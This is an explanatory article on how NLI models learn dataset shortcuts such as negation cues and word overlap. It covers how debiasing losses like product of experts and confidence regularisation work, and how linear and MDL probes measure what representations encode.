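# How debiasing changes what natural language inference models represent

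## What shortcuts do natural language inference models learn?

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it could be true or false. Researchers also call the task recognizing textual entailment, and since the mid-2000s they have used it to test how well programs capture the meaning of sentences.

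Models trained on the large NLI datasets score well, but part of the score comes from accidental patterns in the data. In these datasets, a hypothesis that contains "nobody" usually contradicts the premise, so a model can often find the right label without using the premise. A shortcut feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in general. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or the model that aims to make predictions depend less on a shortcut feature. Debiased models tend to do better on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Whether debiasing also changes the information that the model computes about the sentences is a separate question that is harder to test.

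### How crowdworkers wrote the data

The shortcuts go back to the way people produced the training examples. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave an example for each label, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

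- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The caption gives neither the dogs' age nor their reason for running.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

About 2,500 workers contributed. Four more workers labeled roughly a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases. The labels are therefore mostly sound, but the way the workers worded the hypotheses causes problems.

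Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same procedure to build MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs, which they describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Only five genres appear in the training data, so MultiNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

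In both projects, workers had to write three sentences for every premise. To write a false sentence quickly, a worker can add "not" or say that everyone is asleep. A true sentence takes even less effort, since deleting a few words from the premise is often enough. When workers repeat these habits over hundreds of thousands of pairs, they leave patterns that a model can learn.

### Cues in the hypothesis alone

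The simplest way to detect these patterns is to hide the premise. The three labels are about equally common, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should be right about a third of the time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a text classifier that largely ignores word order, on hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the matched and mismatched sets of MultiNLI, compared with 34% to 35% for always guessing the most common label.

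In parallel, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of test with a recurrent neural network and reported accuracies of 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. Both results are best read as lower bounds, because a stronger classifier can predict more labels correctly from the hypothesis alone. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reported 60.4% on mismatched MultiNLI with a hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model released in 2019.

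Negation is the best-known cue. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses were labelled contradiction, as were 84% of those of "no", 90% of "alone" and 93% of "empty". Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. Both ideas appear in the example from the instructions, which probably primed the workers. They caution that even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the hypothesis-only scores come from many small cues combined.

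These patterns don't make any single example wrong. Negation affects meaning, and a sentence with "not" often contradicts one without it. Errors arise when a model predicts the label from the word alone. For example, the premise "The door is closed" entails the hypothesis "The door is not open", but a model that relies on "not" would label the pair a contradiction.

To see how much full NLI models rely on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" subset, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" subset, which it got wrong. They then retrained three strong models of the time on the full training data, including premises. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard subset. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy subset and 64.1% on the hard subset. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation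 by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) later split MultiNLI's validation data the same way, which gave researchers a hard set they could score themselves.

The gap of twenty points or more is good evidence of reliance on hypothesis cues, but not proof. Hard examples may also be hard for reasons unrelated to these cues, and DIIN's score of 64.1% is far above chance, so it must also have used the premise. The hard subsets also contain patterns of their own. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves mostly neutral or entailed examples with that word, so "no" becomes a cue against contradiction.

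### Word overlap and the HANS test

The second family of shortcuts involves both the premise and the hypothesis. Some workers wrote entailed hypotheses by trimming the premise, so 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can learn from this that a hypothesis made up of the premise's words is entailed.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before. To expose them, it introduces a challenge set, a set of test examples on some or all of which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). The table gives each rule, a pair on which it fails, the numbers of MultiNLI training pairs that support and contradict it, and BERT's accuracy on HANS. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, a language model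 that Google researchers released in 2018, on MultiNLI in the ordinary way.

| Rule | Pair on which it fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against | BERT, rule right / rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 | 95% / 16% |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 | 99% / 4% |
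| Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 | 98% / 16% |

Nearly nine in ten of the relevant MultiNLI pairs agree with lexical overlap, which shows why a model would learn the rule. Of the 261 that do not, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by adding a second shortcut based on negation while keeping the first. That leaves 128 counterexamples in a training set of 392,702 pairs.

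To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates per rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so common sense about who does what doesn't help. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the difference between neutral and contradiction was often unclear in these sentences.

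In one example of the test, the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so the overlap rule predicts entailment. But in the premise the judge did the paying, which doesn't imply that the actor paid anybody, so the correct label is non-entailment. Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The judge was paid by the actor", which does entail the hypothesis. The two premises contain the same words and the hypothesis is unchanged, so a model can only separate the two cases by word order, not by word overlap or a cue in the hypothesis. On pairs of this passive type, BERT labelled 100% of the entailed cases correctly and 0% of the non-entailed ones.

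The same BERT model scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set, which does not reveal the problem. People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but unlike BERT, Mechanical Turk participants were almost equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs, averaging 76% overall. Three annotators with a background in linguistics averaged 97%.

Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Accuracy on the non-entailed half is therefore more informative than overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues report overall accuracies of 63.8% for the smaller version of BERT and 80.0% for the larger version of RoBERTa, both without debiasing, so better pretraining alone seems to weaken the shortcut. Researchers still use HANS on newer models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applied it to Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model fine-tuned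 on MultiNLI. How well HANS measures reliance on overlap is debatable.

A model does not necessarily use every pattern in its training data, so Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested which cues affect a model's predictions. They had one language model rewrite examples to remove a suspected cue without changing the relation between the sentences, had another language model check the result, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten candidate cues, a BERT model trained on MultiNLI relied on nine and a RoBERTa model on six. The RoBERTa model did not respond to the contradiction cues that affected BERT. Two models can thus learn different shortcuts from the same data, so a debiasing result for one model may not hold for another.

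### The representation and the final classifier

BERT is trained in two stages (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). The first, pretraining, uses about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The training procedure hides part of the text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at filling the gaps. The model also learns to judge whether one passage follows another in the original text. Neither task requires human labels. The second stage, fine-tuning, further adjusts the same parameters using labelled examples of a particular task, such as NLI.

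The fine-tuned model consists of an encoder and a final classifier. The encoder processes the premise and hypothesis together and represents the pair as a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT. The final classifier multiplies this vector by a set of weights to get a score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities. The encoder has about 110 million parameters, while the final classifier for three labels has 2,304 (3 × 768). In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) write the model as f(x) = F(R(x)), where x is the sentence pair, R is the encoder and F is the final classifier.

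HANS and the hard subsets test the two parts of f together. Earlier tests had shown that the same version of BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some information about which noun is the subject. Yet after training on MultiNLI, it scored 0% on HANS pairs that merely exchange subject and object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model most likely had information about subjects and objects, but that training on MultiNLI had not taught it how to use that information for inference. They inferred this from the model's behaviour and did not examine its representations.

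They also showed that a high score on HANS doesn't prove a model has stopped using shortcuts. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT got nearly everything in HANS right. They then left some sentence types out of the added examples, including passive premises that entail their hypothesis, and BERT scored 0% on those passives. The added data still contained passive premises that don't entail their hypothesis, so BERT may have learned that a passive premise means non-entailment, apparently replacing one shortcut with another.

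A simplified calculation shows why behaviour alone cannot locate the change. Suppose that the representation is z = u + o·v. Here o is 1 if every hypothesis word occurs in the premise and 0 otherwise, v is the direction in which the encoder records this fact, and u is everything else. With weights w for a given label, that label's score is w·u + o(w·v). The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so overlap favours entailment exactly when w·v is larger for entailment than for the other labels. Debiasing can remove this push in two ways:

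- The encoder stops recording overlap, so that v is zero. This is a representational fix.
- The encoder goes on recording overlap, but the weights change until w·v is the same for every label. This is a behavioural fix: the feature is still there and the final classifier no longer acts on it.

Alternatively, the push may remain, but a stronger signal in u, such as one about word order, outweighs it on the pairs that matter. All three changes can produce the same labels on HANS, even if real encoders don't store overlap along a single direction.

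Mendelson and Belinkov observe that work on debiasing tends to assume that if a model does better on a challenge set, its representation must contain more robust features. This assumption matters most when someone keeps the encoder and trains a new final classifier. The new classifier cannot use overlap if the representation no longer encodes it, but it can relearn the shortcut if overlap is still encoded and the new training data reward using it.

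## How do debiasing methods change training?

In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the true label. The loss is almost zero when the model is confident and right, and high when it is confident and wrong. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, counting every example equally. Since most MultiNLI pairs with full word overlap are entailments, a model can quickly lower its total loss by raising the entailment score whenever the words overlap.

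Most debiasing methods in this literature change the loss and keep the data and the architecture the same. Researchers first train a bias-only model, a deliberately weak model that captures the shortcut, to predict the NLI labels. The probability it assigns to the true label indicates how far the shortcut alone solves an example. They then train the main model, the one they want to debias, with a loss that gives less influence to examples the shortcut solves. At test time they use only the main model.

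*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) and *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) proposed this recipe at about the same time. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses it, with a hypothesis-only model.

### Building the bias-only model

If researchers already know the shortcut, they can choose the bias-only model's inputs by hand. To target word overlap, Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier on five features of a sentence pair. The features are whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, what share of them do, and two measures of how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. None of these features shows who did what to whom, so the classifier cannot do the inference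 properly. For cues in the hypothesis, researchers usually use a hypothesis-only classifier.

He and colleagues also tried a broader bias-only model that adds up the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order. It reached 66.1% accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 52.5% for their hypothesis-only BERT. They acknowledge that this model captures some real meaning, so its accuracy comes only partly from shortcuts.

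A hand-built bias-only model corrects only for the shortcut it captures. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, a BERT model debiased against hypothesis cues scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below the baseline's 61.9%. Adding a second bias-only model for overlap raised the score to 68.0% and kept most of the gain on the hard subset of MultiNLI.

Two other approaches do not require researchers to identify the shortcut first. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train a copy of the main model on a small random subset of the data, because a model that has seen little data should rely mainly on shortcuts. They base this on an experiment in which they added an artificial cue to some MultiNLI examples. BERT learned the cue early in training, when it was almost always right if the cue matched the label and almost always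 wrong if it did not.

For MultiNLI, they made three training passes over 2,000 examples. The repetition matters because a model that saw 5,000 examples once gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4, barely above the one third expected from random guessing. Such a model would give nearly every example the same weight. They looked for settings that gave 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training examples, with more than 90% of predictions above a probability of 0.9. They trained ten of these models with different random seeds. Accuracy was 79% to 85% on examples that a simple overlap classifier gets right and 56% to 59% on the rest, with a similar gap for hypothesis cues. One run never got beyond random guessing, but such a failure is easy to spot and discard.

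*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) limits the size of the bias-only model instead of its data. The model is a TinyBERT with 4 million parameters, fine-tuned on all of MultiNLI. It scored 67% on MultiNLI, 99.8% on the entailed half of HANS and 0.4% on the non-entailed half, so it almost always follows the overlap rule. The paper also examines 1,000 training examples on which the model was confident and wrong. In 43% of them it predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it predicted entailment for a pair with high word overlap. These are the two best-known NLI shortcuts, and the model learned them without either being specified in advance.

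However, a weak general model also solves some examples by legitimate means, so the main model learns less from those too. Utama and colleagues report 80.7% accuracy on MultiNLI for a main model trained this way with a product of experts, one of the losses described below. That is 2.2 points lower than with a hand-built overlap model, although accuracy on HANS was about the same.

### Training the two models in turn or together

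He and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, Utama and colleagues, and Sanh and colleagues all use the two-stage version. They train the bias-only model first and then freeze its parameters, so its predictions for each training example stay fixed. One risk is overfitting. If the bias-only model memorises its training examples, it gives the correct label a high probability on all of them, including those where the shortcut fails. Utama and colleagues avoid this by training the bias-only model on a small subset and using its predictions on the other examples.

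End-to-end training updates the main and bias-only models at the same time, which saves a training stage. The two may then share an encoder, with the bias-only classifier reading the main model's representation of the hypothesis. The bias-only classifier's loss could train the shared encoder to represent the shortcut more clearly, so *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* does not let that loss change any shared parameters. This stops the bias-only model from adding shortcut information to the encoder, but it doesn't remove what is already there.

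*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) builds the bias-only model from the main model's shallow representations and trains the two together. Confidence regularisation, described below, is hard to train end to end because it needs a third model that has already finished training, as Mendelson and Belinkov note.

### Changing the weight of each example

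From here on, p is the main model's probability for the true label and b is the bias-only model's. Example reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss by one minus b:

L = −(1 − b) log p

An example counts for a tenth of its normal weight if the bias-only model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and for nine tenths if that probability is 0.1. Liu and colleagues also divide the weights by their sum in each batch, as do Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, so only the relative weights within a batch matter.

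Debiased focal loss, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, adds an exponent γ that controls how steeply the weight falls:

L = −(1 − b)^γ log p

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and with γ = 1 it is reweighting. The paper uses γ = 2, which gives weights of 0.01 and 0.81 in the two cases above. An example that the shortcut solves then has almost no influence on training.

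Subsampling removes examples from the training data. As a baseline, He and colleagues dropped every training example that the bias-only model classified correctly and trained on the rest. This is equivalent to reweighting each example by either zero or one. A bias-only model with 66% accuracy removes about two thirds of the data, and He and colleagues report a significant loss of accuracy on the original test data. A milder form keeps equal numbers of examples that follow the biased rule and examples that break it. For the overlap rule in MultiNLI, one could keep all 261 exceptions and a random 261 of the pairs that follow the rule. Entailment and non-entailment would then be equally common among the remaining pairs with full overlap.

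All these methods need examples on which the shortcut fails. Clark and colleagues showed the limits of reweighting by adding to MultiNLI hypotheses a token that almost always ruled out one label but didn't indicate which of the other two was right. The bias-only model gave the true label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, so the weights hardly differed. The main model was a recurrent network. On test data where the token was random, its accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with a product of experts.

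### Combining the two models' predictions

A product of experts multiplies the probabilities of the two models label by label and rescales them to sum to one. For label k:

qₖ = pₖbₖ / (sum of pⱼbⱼ over all labels j)

The loss is −log q, where q is the combined probability for the true label. Training updates only the main model's parameters. If the bias-only model already gives the true label a high probability, the product is close to correct, so the main model changes little.

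Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. They split the input into the shortcut features and everything else, and assume the two are independent once the label is known. A label's probability given the whole input is then proportional to its probability given everything else, times its probability given the shortcut features, divided by how common the label is. The last factor can be ignored because the NLI labels are about equally common. If the bias-only model supplies the probability given the shortcut features, the main model should learn to supply the probability given everything else.

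The independence assumption often fails. To test this, Clark and colleagues added a token to the hypothesis that usually matched the label, plus a marker that showed whether the token was informative or random. The bias-only model saw only the token. When the marker showed that the token was random, the main model gave the token's label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for an unbiased model. The main model had learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction, which caused errors when the main model was used alone.

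The remedy, the learned-mixin, raises the bias-only probabilities to a power that the main model sets for each example, so the main model can switch the bias-only model off. In the same test, the average rose to 34.5%. But the main model can also set the power to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. An added penalty discourages this, but its strength had to be tuned on the test set. For BERT on HANS, plain reweighting scored 69.2%, higher than the product (67.9%), the learned-mixin with the penalty (66.2%) and the learned-mixin without it (64.0%).

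Training with the product loss also lowers accuracy on ordinary data. With TinyBERT as the bias-only model, Sanh and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%. But accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailed half and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. Adding the ordinary loss to the product loss recovered most of the lost MultiNLI accuracy but reduced accuracy on the non-entailed half to 41.4%.

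Utama and colleagues tried to reduce this loss of accuracy by gradually weakening the bias-only model's influence during training. This raised their product model's accuracy on MultiNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered its HANS score from 68.5% to 66.8%. On a paraphrase task, where they used reweighting, they also tried reducing the influence to zero by the end of training. The model then returned to roughly baseline performance on the challenge set, so it seems that a model can relearn the shortcut from late exposure to the full data.

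### Lowering the confidence of the target

The other losses reduce what the main model can learn from examples that the shortcut solves. In *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), confidence regularisation keeps these examples but makes their targets less certain. Researchers first train a teacher, a model identical in design to the main model, in the ordinary way. The teacher gives each label k a probability tₖ, and they flatten these probabilities according to b:

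sₖ = tₖ^(1 − b) / (sum of tⱼ^(1 − b) over all labels j)

They then train the main model to match the flattened probabilities, with the loss −(sum of sₖ log pₖ over all labels k). If b is close to 0, the target stays close to the teacher's original probabilities. If b is close to 1, all labels get nearly the same probability. For values in between, the teacher's top label still has the highest probability, so the main model can learn from the example, but the loss discourages it from being confident.

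Confidence regularisation seems to avoid most of the loss of accuracy on ordinary data. With an overlap-based bias-only model, it raised BERT's HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84.3%. With a bias-only model that targeted hypothesis cues, it scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 78.3% on the hard subset. A product of experts did better on the hard subset, at 79.8%, but worse overall, at 83.5%.

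### One example under every loss

In a simplified example, a task has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. One training pair has the premise "The doctor and the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The doctor danced". Another has the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". Both hypotheses use only words from their premise, so a bias-only model that relies on word overlap gives entailment a probability of 0.9 in both cases. Entailment is the true label for the first pair, but the true label for the second is non-entailment, to which the bias-only model gives a probability of 0.1.

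The gradient on the true label's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) measures how strongly training on an example raises that score. In ordinary training, the gradient's size is 1 − p, which is 0.5 for both pairs.

Under a product of experts, the gradient has size 1 − q. For the first pair, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for entailment and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for non-entailment. The true label's combined probability is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9, so the gradient has size 0.1. For the second pair, the true label's combined probability is 0.1, so the gradient has size 0.9.

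Reweighting and focal loss multiply the ordinary gradient by the example's weight. For confidence regularisation, suppose the teacher gives the true label 0.95 in both pairs. With b = 0.9, the exponent is 0.1, so the new target is 0.95^0.1 / (0.95^0.1 + 0.05^0.1), or about 0.57. With b = 0.1, the target is about 0.93. The gradient is the difference between the target and the main model's prediction of 0.5.

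The last column of the table adds up the pushes from ten overlapping pairs, nine like the first and one like the second, which is close to the ratio in MultiNLI. A positive total means that the ten pairs raise the score for entailment overall.

| Loss | Shortcut right (b = 0.9) | Shortcut wrong (b = 0.1) | Net push towards entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Subsampling (drop what the bias-only model gets right) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
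| Reweighting | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.005 | 0.405 | −0.36 |
| Product of experts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

In ordinary training, the nine typical pairs outweigh the exception and the model learns the overlap rule. Under reweighting and the product of experts, the exception exactly balances the other nine, so overlap alone no longer favours either label. Focal loss and this form of subsampling go further and push the model away from entailment, while confidence regularisation still pushes it slightly towards entailment. These comparisons cover only the first step of training from a model that gives both labels equal probability, and real training pairs differ in many other ways that a model can use.

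The losses also behave differently as the main model improves. Suppose it now gives the true label in the "I care" pair a probability of 0.9. Ordinary training pushes with a strength of 0.1 and reweighting with 0.09. Under a product of experts, the two models' opposite predictions cancel out, so the combined probability is 0.5 and the push is also 0.5. Sanh and colleagues likewise note in their analysis of the gradient that when the bias-only model is confidently wrong, the main model continues to receive a signal even after it has classified the example correctly.

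### What the losses do not constrain

In every formula above, the main model appears only through its label probabilities. The rest of each formula consists of the bias-only model's predictions and, in confidence regularisation, the teacher's. The losses constrain the main model's outputs or change how much each example counts, but none has a term that penalises encoding the shortcut in the representation.

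The previous section simplified the representation to z = u + o·v. With this representation, a representational fix (v is zero) and a behavioural fix (w·v is the same for every label) can give identical probabilities for every sentence pair. Each of these losses then has the same value for both fixes, so it cannot favour either.

He and colleagues come closest to an explicit penalty on the shortcut, showing that the product-of-experts objective equals the ordinary one plus a term that discourages similarity between the main model's probabilities and the bias-only model's. But this term also compares only predictions. A product of experts can even reward a model for encoding the shortcut. In Clark and colleagues' test with the informative marker, the main model could cancel the bias-only model's output only by predicting it, which required information about the marker.

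The researchers who designed these losses mostly did not intend to remove information. He and colleagues state that they do not debias the representation, because shortcut features in text, such as negation, are often mixed with useful meaning. They see the problem as the relation between the feature and the label. Clark and colleagues also describe the features they target as essential to the task, but they write that an ideal method would block the model from using the shortcut and make it solve the same examples by other means. They suspect that this would require control over how the model solves each example. These losses have no term that acts on the representation itself. Other methods add one, for instance by training the encoder against a classifier that is trained to recover the shortcut.

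## How is information inside a model measured?

Researchers have to examine a model's representations to tell a representational fix from a behavioural one. Each representation is a vector whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so researchers train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from it. If a probe can predict from the vector alone whether the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, the vector must contain information about word overlap or something correlated with it.

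### How a linear probe works

Mendelson and Belinkov probed for word overlap in MultiNLI in five steps:

1. They labelled a sentence pair "yes" if all the hypothesis words occur in the premise and "no" otherwise. A simple program can do this from the text.
2. They kept every "yes" pair and drew an equal number of "no" pairs at random, which gave 18,542 pairs for training and 464 for testing. Random guessing is therefore right half the time.
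3. They removed the final classifier from a trained NLI model, ran each pair through the encoder and saved the resulting vector. The encoder's parameters stayed frozen.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict "yes" or "no" from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Training changed only the probe's own weights.
5. They measured the probe's accuracy on the test pairs.

In the simplified representation z = u + o·v, the probe's weights are trained to give a high score when o is 1 and a low score when o is 0. This works if v is not zero and the variation in u does not obscure the difference. The probe's accuracy does not depend on how the final classifier uses v. A behavioural fix therefore leaves that accuracy high, while a representational fix should bring it close to 50%. It may stay slightly higher because u can contain correlated properties, such as the length of the hypothesis.

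### Why accuracy alone misleads

A probe also learns from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole input. High accuracy may then reflect the probe's ability more than how the model organises information.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model slightly older than BERT, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Because these labels are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. They call the probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

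A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe does almost as well on meaningless labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units left accuracy at 97.2% on the real labels and lowered it to 80.6% on the random ones.

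Probes can also extract information from untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's trained word vectors into a recurrent network with random weights, and a linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. Mendelson and Belinkov's probe detected word overlap with 59.7% accuracy in a BERT model whose weights were all random. A random network preserves some information about its input, which the probe can use. Probing results therefore need to be compared with results from an untrained network.

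*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one label, so the best probe just memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone, because the task depends on word identity, which is easier to read from some representations than from others. Control tasks also rely on words that recur. Most sentence pairs occur only once, so control tasks do not extend easily to properties of whole pairs.

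### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that also reflects how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations of all the examples. Only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. This is the ordinary training loss, with the logarithm in base 2 instead of base e. A label takes 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, one bit if p is 0.5 and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1.

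The receiver does not have the trained probe at the start, so the total has to include the cost of conveying it. Otherwise, a probe that had memorised every label would make transmission look almost free. Online coding includes this cost indirectly. The two sides agree in advance on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure, and then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits a small first portion of the labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
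2. Both sides train the same probe on that portion.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next portion, at −log₂ p bits per label.
4. Both sides train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no labels remain.

With t₁ labels in the first portion, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − (sum of log₂ p over all later labels)

where each p comes from a probe that has not yet seen the label. If the property is easy to read from the representation, the early probes already predict well and the total stays low. If a probe needs most of the data to become accurate, the sender has spent many bits by then.

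Compression compares this total with the cost of sending n labels without the representation:

compression = L_uniform / L_online, where L_uniform = n log₂ K

For Mendelson and Belinkov's overlap data, K is 2 and n is 18,542, so encoding the labels without the representation takes 18,542 bits. The first portion is 2% of the data, or about 371 labels at one bit each. The probe trained on this portion encodes the next 1%, about 185 labels. If it gives every true label a probability of 0.7, they take about 95 bits instead of 185. The last probe trains on 67.6% of the data and encodes the remaining 6,008 labels, which take about 913 bits if it gives every true label a probability of 0.9.

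Mendelson and Belinkov report a compression of 3.2 for the baseline BERT and up to 4.9 for debiased models. By the definition above, the totals are:

| Compression | Total cost | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (representation does not help) | 18,542 bits | 1 bit |
| 3.2 | about 5,794 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 4.9 | about 3,784 bits | 0.20 bits |

These absolute values may be too high. The reported compression for the random BERT is 1.4, but a probe that is right 59.7% of the time, and equally confident throughout, would need about 0.97 bits per label, a compression of only 1.03. The reported value is close to 1.44, which a useless representation would get if the uniform code were counted in bits and the online code with natural logarithms. If so, the true totals for 3.2 and 4.9 would be about 8,400 and 5,500 bits. This error would inflate all the values by about the same factor, so comparisons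 between models would still hold.

Voita and Titov show that code length can separate cases where accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's word vectors, before the model adds any context, their probe scored 96.3% on the random labels of the control task and 93.7% on real parts of speech. But the random labels took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while code length never did. A second code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

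Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, probes scored 97.8% on ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% on a random one. Encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained layer and 294,000 with the random one.

### Encoded, extractable and used

Probing results can seem to support three different claims:

- **The representation encodes the property.** Some function can recover the property from the vector. In the simplified representation, v is not zero.
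- **The property is easy to extract.** A simple probe can recover it from few examples. This depends on how long v is compared with the variation of u in the same direction.
- **The model uses the property.** The model's predictions would change if the representation no longer contained it. For the final classifier, this means that w·v differs between labels.

Saying that a model encodes a property is a weak claim. The two input sentences determine whether their words overlap, so an encoder that just copied its input would encode overlap perfectly. Compression measures how easily a property can be extracted, and it can rise without any new information if v becomes longer or u varies less. Neither change involves the final classifier's weights w, so compression cannot show whether the model uses the property.

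Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether NLI models encode properties that don't help with the task. From MultiNLI, they selected 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences had past-tense main verbs. If every sentence has the same tense, tense cannot help a model choose between the labels. They trained some models on these pairs and others on an equally large random sample of MultiNLI, then probed both groups for tense on a separate set of sentences. They ran similar tests using pairs in which all subjects were singular and pairs in which all direct objects were singular.

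The models were recurrent networks and a simpler model that adds up word vectors. For one of the recurrent networks, the probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property varied in the training data:

| Property | Trained on a random sample | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

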